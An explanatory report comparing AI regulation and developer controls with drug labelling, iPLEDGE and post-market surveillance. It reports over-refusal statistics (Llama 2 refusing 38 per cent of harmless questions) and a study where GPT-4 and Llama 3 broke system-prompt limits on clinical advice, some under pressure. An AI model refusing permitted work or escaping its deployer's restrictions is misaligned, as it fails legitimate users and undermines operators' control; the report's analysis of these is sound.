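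The EU's 2026 amendments ban AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A provider violates the ban if it intends such output, or if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A provider can therefore break the law through other people's misuse of its system. FDA, by contrast, does not treat a drug company's knowledge of off-label prescribing as proof of intent.

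### How general-purpose models fit

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act gives its developer a separate set of duties. The developer must prepare technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. Both must describe the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it can be built into, and the developer's acceptable use policy. Developers who release a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from both requirements, unless the model is among the most capable.

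Usage policies like Anthropic's and OpenAI's therefore belong in documents that EU law requires, but the Act does not determine which uses a policy must forbid. The description of intended tasks in these documents partly corresponds to the indications on a drug label, but it only describes the product. A developer can make it as broad as "writing, analysis and coding" without submitting evidence that the model does any of these well.

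The company that gives the model a particular job has to supply the rest. This division is sensible because a developer cannot test every service that customers might build, but it depends on the developer providing good enough information. If the developer never measured how the model handles CVs in Polish, a company that builds a recruitment service for Poland has to find out for itself.

The Act's bans are closer to contraindications, because a legislature chose them and they apply to every seller. One forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Another forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime. Anthropic's clause on emotions and OpenAI's on crime prediction resemble these bans, which may explain why neither company cites its own evidence for its clause.

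### Which EU duties apply now

The bans were the first part of the Act to take effect, in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose AI followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Rules on telling people about certain uses of AI, such as when they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The ban on systems that create intimate images has applied only since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's regulator, AKOS.

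Almost all the rules that resemble drug labelling have yet to take effect. The instructions for use, the deployer's duty to follow them and the rule on changed purposes all belong to the AI Act's high-risk provisions. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for listed purposes such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to late technical standards and national supervisory bodies, which would have left companies having to comply without knowing exactly how.

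A system already on sale before the relevant date is mostly exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design later changes significantly. The 1962 US drug law, by contrast, also applied to drugs already on sale.

The delay affects medical AI less because European device law already requires manufacturers to state a device's indications, contraindications, patient groups and intended users. The amended AI Act lets the Commission remove requirements that duplicate device law, as long as the level of protection does not fall.

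### A hiring tool built on a general-purpose model

Suppose an invented software company, the vendor, builds a tool on a general-purpose model to rank applicants for shop jobs. A retailer with 200 branches subscribes. The vendor's instructions might read:

> The tool ranks applications for sales and stockroom jobs from CVs in French or German. A recruiter must read every application the tool places in the bottom half. The vendor has not tested it for management posts or for applicants under 18.

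Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk purposes. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Ranking applicants by suitability is profiling, so a system that does this is not exempt.

| Who | What they owe | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Documentation of the model's tasks and limits, with its acceptable use policy | August 2025 |
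| Vendor | No function that reads applicants' emotions from video interviews | February 2025 |
| Vendor | Risk assessment, suitable data, testing, instructions for use, a design that allows human oversight, and an entry in an EU database | December 2027 |
| Retailer | Use within the instructions, a trained reviewer with real authority, records, and notice to applicants | December 2027 |

Until December 2027, many of these safeguards depend on contracts. If the model is Anthropic's, the company's usage policy already requires that a qualified person review the recommendations and that applicants be told about the AI. EU data-protection law also restricts important decisions made solely by automated means. But the retailer has no right under the AI Act to see how accurate the tool was in testing, and an applicant the tool ranked 180th has little chance of learning why.

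Suppose the retailer then runs the same tool on its staff to decide whom to dismiss. From December 2027 this would breach the duty to follow the instructions, but it is less certain whether the retailer would also become the provider. The Act's definition of a "substantial modification" includes a change to a system that alters its assessed purpose. Connecting the tool to attendance records changes the system, but a retailer that only uploads employees' CVs instead of applicants' can argue that the software is unchanged.

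The retailer might also cancel its subscription and have a branch manager paste CVs into a general chatbot. The manager would be giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose it did not have before, so the retailer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to document and test a product whose training data it has never seen. Few retailers could do this, so the rule would in effect ban most of them from using a chatbot this way. The developer could refuse to help if its terms clearly excluded high-risk uses. A policy like Anthropic's, which allows employment decisions on conditions, probably would not count as a clear exclusion.

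A manager using a chatbot to rank job applicants is also the hardest case to detect. The vendor's tool has a name, a contract and an entry in a database, but an outsider cannot tell whether the manager's chatbot is ranking applicants or rewriting a shift rota. The rules are therefore likely to burden companies that sell dedicated, tested products more than managers who use a chatbot in an untested way, and some employers may even choose the chatbot to avoid paperwork.

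### What FDA requires on AI devices, and what Gerke would add

In the United States, a company that seeks FDA's permission to sell a medical device must state the device's indications for use. For a prescription device, the labelling must also list relevant hazards, contraindications, side effects and precautions for practitioners. FDA defines a contraindication for devices much as it does for drugs.

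A device's indication can rest on less evidence than a drug's. Companies bring most AI devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to products already on sale. A program that marks suspicious areas on a scan may qualify by matching the accuracy of an earlier program, without a trial of whether patients do better.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, argued in the *George Washington Law Review* in 2023 that these labelling rules are insufficient for AI. They date from before machine learning and set no standard for describing the data a device learned from. FDA had asked for extra information on a few AI devices case by case, which left users unable to count on finding the same facts on each. Gerke proposed that every label should cover eleven types of information:

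1. Model identifiers, such as its name
2. Model type
3. Model characteristics
4. Indications for use
5. Validation and performance
6. Details of the data sets
7. Preparation before use, and application
8. Limitations, warnings and precautions
9. Alternative choices
10. Privacy and security
11. General information

Several of these, including the indications and warnings, are already standard on device labels. The information about data matters most, because a radiologist can't otherwise tell whether the data included patients like the one being examined. "Alternative choices" is also valuable, because developers seldom volunteer that a simpler method works nearly as well.

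Gerke would present all this in a panel like the nutrition label on packaged food, and would update the label of a continuously learning device as the device changes. Unlike the sugar content of a food, though, a program's accuracy depends on the patients it is used on. If a sepsis alert catches 80 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other patients, then 47 per cent of its alerts are correct on a ward where 10 per cent of patients develop sepsis. On a ward where 1 per cent do, 7 per cent of its alerts are correct. A label that gave only one of these figures would mislead staff on the other ward.

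FDA has moved closer to Gerke's position. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies disclose on the label that a device uses AI, and describe its inputs, outputs, development data, performance and known limitations. The draft also includes a sample model card. Such guidance does not bind companies, and FDA can drop a recommendation more easily than a regulation.

### Duke's one-page label

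In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University had already published a one-page label of this kind, "Model Facts", which describes Duke's own program for predicting sepsis to clinicians. It states which patients the model is for, which data and hospital it learned from, and how accurate it was in different tests. It warns that the model does not diagnose sepsis and should not be used in intensive care, or at another hospital, without further evaluation. It also lists reasons to stop using the model, such as a major change in the hospital's data.

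Duke's page covers most of Gerke's list but has no section on alternatives or privacy. It goes beyond a drug label in one way, by telling a hospital adopting the product to test it on local patients before relying on it.

The label can be short because the model has only one use. Its instruction not to use the model in intensive care is useful because a hospital can leave the program switched off there. Sendak's team also had little reason to exaggerate the model's merits, since they were writing for colleagues, not customers. But they published only a design and did not test whether clinicians who read the label made better decisions, so Duke's label does not answer ONC's complaint that nobody at the bedside reads such documents.

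### What developers disclose when no law compels them

With HTI-1 about to lapse and the EU's high-risk rules a year away, most of what users learn about an AI model is what its developer chooses to publish. In 2024 Weixin Liang, James Zou and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where anyone can share AI models. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, although those with one accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. Roughly three-quarters of the cards described how the developer had trained the model. Fewer than a fifth had a completed section on limitations, and no larger share had one on evaluation.

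Developers thus mostly left out the information a drug label is meant to provide. Some of the reasons are innocent. A student who shares an experimental model already knows how it was trained, but finding its limitations takes more work. A commercial developer has the money for that work but may not want to publish the results. The researchers also added detailed model cards to 42 models without them, and downloads then tended to rise. This suggests that good documentation may attract users, but it doesn't show that disclosing a model's failures would.

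Large companies do not reliably do better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores major developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average was 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in the December 2025 edition. The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies in between, so the fall does not prove that individual developers became more secretive. The gap between companies is more informative, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney scoring 14 each. Companies can evidently stay in business whether they disclose almost everything the index covers or almost nothing.

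## Blocking a forbidden use

Even if a developer discloses every limit of its model, it still relies on users to respect those limits. Written warnings on drug labels often failed to change what doctors did. For ordinary drugs, several people can step in when a warning fails. For a few very dangerous drugs, the FDA allows supply only with proof that the patient meets set conditions. An AI developer has to build its own checks, mostly in software.

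### Who can stop a prescription

The first check on an ordinary drug is the prescriber, who can refuse a patient's request and answers to a state board for bad decisions. The pharmacist can then decline to fill a prescription that looks dangerous or forged, but seldom knows the diagnosis and so cannot tell whether the use is off-label. Often only the insurer asks what the drug is for, because it may require a diagnosis before it pays. The insurer is not involved when the patient pays cash, and it has little reason to ask about a drug as cheap as trazodone.

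In 2007 Congress gave FDA a stronger tool, the Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS). FDA can require this safety programme when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Under the strictest versions, only certified doctors may prescribe the drug, only certified pharmacies may dispense it, and the pharmacy must have evidence that the patient can take it safely.

### How isotretinoin reaches a patient

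FDA approved isotretinoin in 1982 for severe nodular acne. The drug works very well, but even brief use in pregnancy can cause life-threatening birth defects, so pregnancy is a contraindication. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes a series of attempts to enforce this contraindication. FDA first relied on the label and on letters to doctors. In 1988 the manufacturer added consent forms and educational material, but data presented in 2000 showed that 36 per cent of the women of childbearing age who took the drug had started it without a pregnancy test.

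From 2001 doctors had to put a yellow sticker on each prescription to confirm that they had counselled and tested the patient. Well over 90 per cent of prescriptions carried the sticker, but about 9 per cent of the women who received one said they had not had a test. The pharmacist could see only the doctor's assurance. In 2005 FDA approved iPLEDGE, a computer system that withholds the drug until the required entries are complete. As of 2023 it worked like this:

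1. Doctors and pharmacies enrol, study a guide and promise to follow the rules, and they repeat this every year. Wholesalers may supply only certified pharmacies.
2. The doctor registers each patient and records whether the patient can become pregnant.
3. A patient who can become pregnant has two negative tests at least 19 days apart, and uses two forms of contraception for a month or commits to abstinence.
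4. Before each month's supply, the patient takes another test and answers questions about the risks. Doctor and patient separately enter the contraception in use, and the system refuses authorisation if the main methods do not match.
5. The pharmacist asks the system for an authorisation number, which it issues only if every requirement is met.
6. The patient collects the capsules within seven days of the test. The pharmacy may dispense at most 30 days' supply, without refills.
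7. The patient takes another test when treatment ends and a last one a month later.

None of these steps checks the diagnosis. Doctors also use isotretinoin off-label for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, and for some inherited skin disorders, and iPLEDGE allows this on the same terms. Even one of the strictest controls in American medicine therefore blocks a contraindicated use but leaves off-label use to the doctor. The programme can block the contraindicated use because there is a cheap test for pregnancy, but no test exists for what someone intends to do with a product.

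### Why pregnancies still occur

FDA judged that iPLEDGE met its goals in all five reporting periods between March 2017 and December 2021. In each period the programme detected 20 to 48 pregnancies before treatment began, and pharmacies dispensed only 0.6 to 2 prescriptions in every 10,000 without authorisation. But the programme also received reports of 182 to 189 other pregnancies per period, between four and nine for each one detected before treatment. More than 93 per cent of these other pregnancies definitely involved exposure to the drug.

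Between 62 and 72 per cent of these patients conceived while taking isotretinoin, and a pregnancy test cannot prevent a later conception. Patients and doctors mostly reported that the patient had not used two methods of contraception, had not remained abstinent, or had used contraception that failed. In each period, between one and eight patients had taken leftover capsules, which no pharmacy could have prevented.

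The *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) FDA Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2023), by IPMG, the group of companies that make isotretinoin, reports fewer than 1 pregnancy per 1,000 patients who could become pregnant. It compares this with 45 unintended pregnancies per 1,000 American women and girls aged 15 to 44. This overstates the difference, because the national figure covers a year and a course of isotretinoin usually lasts 15 to 20 weeks. Over that period, the national rate would be about 13 to 17 per 1,000, which is still far higher than the rate among isotretinoin patients.

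The programme's count is probably too low, however, since a patient who ends a pregnancy early may never tell the dermatologist. In *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure*, Shin, Cheetham and colleagues compared iPLEDGE with the sticker programme it replaced, using data from one integrated health care system. There were 3.11 fetal exposures per 1,000 courses of treatment under the sticker programme and 2.67 under iPLEDGE. With only 29 exposures in total, the study was too small to show whether iPLEDGE reduced the risk. Its confidence interval runs from a 64 per cent fall to a 61 per cent rise.

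International figures also suggest a modest effect. *Use of isotretinoin among girls and women of childbearing age*, a German study, found roughly 3.5 to 6.7 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 users. It cites similar ranges for the United States and Canada, and a much lower one, 0.32 to 0.95, for France. The studies counted pregnancies in different ways, so their figures can't be used to rank the national programmes. But if iPLEDGE were far better than other countries' rules, the American range ought to be clearly lower than the others.

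The authorisation number almost eliminated dispensing without the required checks, but it had much less effect on what patients did afterwards. Any system that vets users at the point of entry has the same weakness.

### The cost of the checks

Under the 2023 rules, a patient who missed the seven-day window for the first prescription had to wait at least 19 days from the last test before taking another. About 15 to 20 per cent of patients who could become pregnant had to wait, and over nearly five years the wait revealed 12 pregnancies. The programme enrols more than 300,000 new patients a year. If half of them can become pregnant, roughly 10,000 patients had treatment delayed for every pregnancy the wait revealed.

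A restricted supply system can also fail because its software fails. When iPLEDGE moved to a new contractor in December 2021, many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in, and some patients had to interrupt treatment. FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)* page records that the agency was still working on the problem with manufacturers a month later.

In February 2026, FDA approved looser rules that end the 19-day wait and let doctors accept home pregnancy tests during and after treatment, though not before it. The agency's own reviewers had recommended against home tests in 2023 because some patients had falsified them, but reported pregnancies had stayed stable when FDA allowed home tests during the Covid-19 pandemic. The changes were due in August, but FDA postponed them to 15 November to allow more testing of the computer system (*Implementation for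 iPLEDGE REMS Modifications Delayed Until November*, 2026).

OncLive's *FDA Requires REMS Modifications to Ease Burden for IMiDs in Multiple Myeloma* (2026) reports similar changes for thalidomide, now a cancer treatment, and two related drugs. FDA is also dropping certain patient surveys for them. Some of the paperwork in such programmes may achieve little. RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection* describes a randomised trial of the agreement form that patients must sign before a medication abortion. Patients surveyed after reading and signing the form knew no more than those surveyed beforehand.

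When FDA ordered the isotretinoin changes in 2023, it explained in its letter to the manufacturers that it was relying on a legal provision for reducing a programme's burden on health care. Someone outside the company can therefore decide that a drug restriction is too burdensome, whereas AI developers mostly make that decision themselves.

### What a developer can do that a pharmacist cannot

A hosted model runs on computers its developer controls, so the developer can intervene at each request, whereas every check on a capsule has to happen before the patient takes it home. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, and run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan questions and answers and block some of them. It can also limit or close accounts that keep sending forbidden requests, and reserve some abilities for customers whose identity it has verified.

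Software can inspect every message sent to an AI system, while a pharmacist sees an isotretinoin patient once a month. But the pharmacist does not work for the drug's manufacturer, whereas the company that earns money from an AI request usually also decides whether to refuse it. Closing an account is a weak penalty if the customer can open another under a different name, which is one reason to verify identity. Determined users can also bypass the safeguards on hosted models.

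### Vetted access to cyber tools

Someone who wants to repair a piece of software and someone who wants to break into it may make identical requests to find its weak points. In February 2026, OpenAI began a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber that takes into account who is asking. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site that summarised the announcement, describes three tiers. Ordinary users kept general access to the model of the time, with classifiers monitoring for cyber activity. Users who passed an identity check got further features for defensive work, and vetted specialists could join a third tier by invitation.

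According to Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026), OpenAI expanded the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for defensive security work. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber* says it refused fewer legitimate tasks and could examine finished software for malware or weaknesses without the source code. OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards".

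| Part of the system | iPLEDGE | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Manufacturers, subject to FDA's approval | OpenAI |
| Who must qualify | Doctors, pharmacies and patients | Security professionals and their organisations |
| What they must show | Training, signed undertakings and, for some patients, pregnancy tests | Identity, plus vetting for the highest tier |
| Check during use | A new authorisation for each month's supply | Automated monitoring, at least of ordinary users |
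| Products covered | Every approved isotretinoin product | OpenAI's models only |
| Measure of success | Pregnancies, which manufacturers report to FDA | **Empty**: no regulator has set one |

The most important difference may be that OpenAI's identity check covers only OpenAI's products. A patient whom iPLEDGE turns away can't get approved isotretinoin from another manufacturer, but a person whom OpenAI rejects can try another developer or an open-weight model. An identity check is also more like the yellow sticker than the pregnancy test, because it gives OpenAI a reason to trust the user but doesn't show what the user will do with the answer. A verified employee may turn against an employer, or someone may steal the employee's password, just as some patients took capsules left over from an earlier prescription.

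OpenAI backs the checks with contract terms. If someone uses a customer's credentials in breach of the programme's rules, the customer must cover any resulting third-party claims against OpenAI, without the usual cap on the customer's liability. This gives employers a strong reason to supervise their staff. Government bodies that cannot legally make such a promise are exempt. The terms allow government users access only for authorised defensive work.

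Anthropic's verification programmes extend to the life sciences. Vetting may be easier in biology than in computer security, where many capable researchers work alone. Many researchers who work with dangerous microbes already answer to a safety committee at their institution, and a developer could ask that committee about a project. But a company can patch a program within days, while a mistake in biology could be much harder to reverse because nobody can recall a pathogen.

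### Whether a model stays within its instructions

Most companies that build on a general-purpose model confine it to one job with a system prompt, a written instruction the model receives before the user's question. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether such an instruction could restrict a model to decision support that FDA does not regulate as a medical device.

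Researchers told the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 to support health professionals without giving specific diagnoses or directives, especially in emergencies. They asked each model about five patients, first about preventive care and then about an emergency such as a stroke, a severe allergic reaction or an opioid overdose. They ran each case five times on each model.

Both models stayed within the rules on preventive care, although Llama 3 sometimes began a forbidden answer that was then replaced by a refusal. In the emergencies, a plain request was enough to get the forbidden advice. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 responses and Llama 3 in 13 of 25 (52 per cent). When the researchers put more pressure on the models, the rates fell to 80 per cent for GPT-4 and 36 per cent for Llama 3.

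The sample was small, and five runs of one case are not five independent tests. Both models are also long out of date, and newer ones may follow instructions better. Still, the result for GPT-4 is too consistent to be chance, and it shows why a company cannot assume that a model will follow a written restriction. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would have companies measure whether each device does so, which it calls scope maintenance.

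Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. If they were right, obeying the instruction would not always have been safe, because an obedient model would not have told a bystander to give naloxone to someone dying of an overdose. But their examples include aspirin as Llama 3's advice for a severe allergic reaction, an overdose and a stroke. Aspirin does not treat an allergic reaction or an overdose, and it can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding. Either the examples contain an error or the researchers judged the advice too generously.

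They call advice outside a device's approved indication "off label", and suggest either better ways to confine a model or a form of approval that does not depend on specific indications. But they tested only a prompt as a way to confine the model. A company can also train a model for one task or block its answers with a separate classifier, and these methods might have worked better.

### Refusing people with good reasons

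Any filter strict enough to stop most misuse will also stop some legitimate users. Röttger and colleagues (2024) wrote 250 harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer, that resemble dangerous ones. Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, refused 38 per cent of them outright with Meta's original system prompt. Developers have since worked to reduce such refusals, but even a better model cannot distinguish honest users from dishonest ones when both would use the same words.

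Because attackers are rare, wrongful refusals are common even when the filter is accurate. If 100 of one million security questions come from attackers, a filter that blocks 95 per cent of attackers' questions and 1 per cent of everyone else's will block 95 questions from attackers and about 10,000 from other people. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would remain under many other assumptions.

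Vetted access can greatly reduce the number of legitimate questions blocked. If 90 per cent of those questions came from verified users who were exempt from the filter, it would wrongly block about 1,000 instead of 10,000. However, if five of the attackers' 100 questions came through verified accounts, the number of attackers' questions answered would roughly double, from five to ten. The programme's value therefore depends on how well the developer screens applicants and whether it keeps monitoring them afterwards.

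When the system blocks an isotretinoin prescription, the patient knows why and how the problem can be corrected. The prescriber can enter a missing test result, and the pharmacist can then request authorisation again. A chatbot user may receive only a brief apology, and may not know whether the topic, the wording or a mistake caused the refusal.

### When only a licence remains

The developer of an open-weight model has none of these controls once someone has downloaded it. The developer does not see the requests and has no account to close. Before release, it can train the model to refuse forbidden requests, but the user can alter the model afterwards. The developer is left with the licence, the contract that sets the terms for using the model.

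Licences differ in how much they forbid. OpenAI's licence for Whisper restricts no uses, whereas Meta's terms for Llama 3 prohibited the unlicensed practice of medicine, among many other uses. In 2022 BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under a licence that forbids using it to give medical advice. Anyone who passes BLOOM on must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

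A licence can influence a hospital or a large company, which has lawyers and assets and does not want to be sued. It has little effect on an anonymous user, because to enforce it the developer would have to learn of the breach, identify the person and prove in court what happened on a private computer. Drug regulators face a similar problem with unapproved medicines sold online, but they can at least seize a parcel, whereas people can copy a model almost for free.

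The developer's lack of control also has advantages. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep patients' records inside the building, and the developer cannot cut it off by mistake or change the model overnight. But a developer cannot limit an ability to vetted users after publishing the weights of a model that has it, so it has to decide at release whether to make the most dangerous abilities available.

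### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

A developer that hosts its model can enforce its contract by cutting off the customer. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, tested this against a customer with government powers.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a court's later account of what followed. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to write "any lawful use"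 into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The restrictions also cover defence contractors when they work for the Pentagon.

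Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of that court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that they would agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood then, so the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems.

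The Pentagon wanted to use the models for every lawful purpose. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model performing functions the department considered authorised and necessary. This fear makes sense only for a product whose maker can change it after the sale. Developers use the same control to enforce their restrictions on ordinary customers, and the court treated it as a reason to consider the developer a risk.

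Anthropic was concerned that the government could use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. More broadly, the company warns that American firms could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

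A military can't easily plan around a tool that might refuse an order, and voters can remove a government but not a company's board. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that problem by buying from someone else. Also stopping contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work is easier to justify if Anthropic might interfere with its models than if it only refused a contract term. Courts have so far reached different conclusions about the government's conduct.

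### Whether the state resembles a prescriber

Once a drug is on the market, its manufacturer generally can't forbid doctors to prescribe it for other lawful purposes. The Pentagon wanted the same freedom with Claude. Doctors and the Pentagon both argue that they understand their own work better than the seller does.

But a doctor prescribes for a patient, who can usually refuse, and a state board can take away the doctor's licence. A person under surveillance has not agreed to it and may never learn of it. Courts and Congress supervise the military, though often afterwards and partly in secret. "Lawful" is also a lower standard than the one doctors should apply when prescribing off-label, because a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested whether the model is reliable enough for it.

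Anthropic's two restrictions would also differ under drug labelling rules. The ban on autonomous weapons would be a contraindication if tests showed that the model chose the wrong target too often, and better models could then make the ban unnecessary. The ban on mass surveillance is a limit on government power, and a more capable model would only strengthen the case for it.

Executions are a closer parallel than ordinary prescribing. Several US states execute prisoners with drugs that FDA approved for medical treatment. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners argued that this was an unapproved use which FDA should stop, but the Supreme Court held that courts could not review the agency's decision not to act. Manufacturers intervened instead. In 2011 Lundbeck had its distributor refuse orders for the sedative pentobarbital from prisons in states that carried out executions, and in 2016 Pfizer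 restricted the sale of seven products to prevent their use in executions.

These companies used contracts with distributors, without FDA's help, to restrict a government's lawful use of their drugs. Anthropic tried to do the same through its terms. The equivalent of the Pentagon's response would have been for a state to ban Pfizer's medicines from its hospitals. The companies' restrictions made the drugs harder to get, but some states switched to other drugs or bought from pharmacies that mix their own, and passed laws to keep suppliers' names secret. If an AI developer forbids a use, a government can likewise turn to a rival developer or to an open-weight model that nobody can switch off.

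## Monitoring use and harm after release

No safeguard stops every harmful use, so someone has to find the harm that gets through and warn later users. For drugs, monitoring is necessary even when everyone follows the label. If a side effect affects 1 user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has only about a 26 per cent chance of including anyone who has it. If a million people take the drug, about 100 will have the side effect.

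### How companies and FDA correct a label

In the United States, doctors and patients can report a suspected side effect to FDA or to the manufacturer, but no law requires them to. The manufacturer must pass the reports it receives on to FDA. As Merck Manuals' *FDA Adverse Events Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard* explains, it must send an expedited report within 15 days if the outcome was serious and the label does not already describe the event. Other reports can wait for a periodic batch. Nobody could apply the same rule to a chatbot, because it has no agreed list of known failures.

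FDA used seven separate databases to process about 6 million adverse event reports a year on drugs and everything else it regulates. In March 2026 it began moving them into a single system that publishes reports in real time instead of every quarter. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) points out that the new system does not change what companies have to submit.

A report is usually the start of an investigation:

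1. Reviewers at FDA or the company look for clusters, such as an event that people report more often with one drug than with similar drugs.
2. They check the suspicion against insurance claims and health records, which let them count everyone who took the drug and compare those people with others who did not.
3. If the existing data cannot settle the matter, FDA can require the company to run a study or a trial. Congress gave it this power in 2007.
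4. The company changes the label. It may add or strengthen a warning immediately and get FDA's approval afterwards. If FDA acts first, the company has 30 days to propose new text or explain why none is needed, and FDA can then order the change.

Single reports matter in this process, even though their quality can be poor. According to FDA's *Sociodemographic characteristics adverse event reporting*, companies use them more often than any other source of information to update the safety sections of a label. The repeated changes to cisapride's label followed such reports.

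### What the reports leave out

Many side effects are never reported to the FDA, because a busy doctor has little reason to fill in a form and a patient may not connect a symptom with a drug. Even when an event is reported, the report does not prove that the drug caused it.

The reports also lack a denominator, the number of people who took the drug. Suppose FDA receives 200 reports of liver injury for drug A and 50 for drug B. If 2 million people take A and 100,000 take B, the reported rate is 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 2,000 for B, so the drug with fewer reports looks five times as dangerous. Even that comparison is misleading if a news story has prompted more of B's users to report. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting* (2017), which estimated what share of known side effects are reported to FDA, had to take its estimates of drug use from separate surveys of outpatient care.

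Insurance claims show how many patients received a drug but seldom why it was prescribed. A claim may list a patient's depression and insomnia without showing which of them the trazodone was for. Eguale's team could compare off-label with on-label use only because the clinics in Quebec recorded the reason for each treatment. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* recommends designing future health records to capture both the reason for treatment and the outcome.

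The same study offers weak evidence that closer observation finds more harm. Patients had 19 per cent more recorded side effects for each unit increase on the researchers' index of continuity of care. Seeing a familiar doctor is unlikely to make people ill, but a doctor who knows a patient may notice more side effects. Sicker patients may also be more likely to stay with one doctor.

### What developers can see

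A drug company does not see patients take its drugs, but the developer of a hosted AI model receives every question and produces every answer, so it can monitor how people use the model after release. Users also often explain why they are asking, while prescriptions seldom record the reason for treatment. Some business customers are an exception because the developer has agreed by contract not to keep their data.

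OpenAI and Anthropic have both published studies based on this access. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) covers adults on consumer plans. The sample was 1.58 million messages from May 2024 to July 2025, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers compared its labels with human judgements on a public set of conversations. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author of the study, describes the method in Forklightning's *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*.

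OpenAI now publishes such data regularly, and its *Signals individual data* (2026) extends to September 2026. Anthropic has a similar series, the Economic Index. In 2025 Anthropic found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected for its working-age population, and Nigeria 0.2 times as much. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) used data from February, with a sample of a million conversations according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Anthropic replaced week-long samples with continuous daily sampling and sorted conversations by what Claude produced.

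| Study | Products covered | Sample | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT, consumer plans | 1.58 million messages | Practical guidance 28.3 per cent, writing 28.1, seeking information 21.3; non-work messages 73 per cent by mid-2025 |
| OpenAI, Signals | ChatGPT, individual accounts | About 100,000 conversations a month in the published method | Images and other media 7.8 per cent of messages in the second quarter of 2026 |
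| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai and direct business access | 1 million conversations | Coding 35 per cent of Claude.ai use |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Mainly Claude's chat and office-work products | Daily samples | Personal use about 35 per cent on weekdays and just under 50 at weekends; explanations 17 per cent of outputs, documents 15, guidance 11 |

These counts can correct impressions formed from anecdotes. Deming notes that a Harvard Business Review article, based on posts in online forums, had named therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. In ChatGPT's own data, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 per cent of messages. Like people who report a drug's side effects, people who post about a use are not a random sample of users. Even so, 1.9 per cent is nearly 50 million messages a day at the volume given in the title of UNU's *What over 2.5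 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

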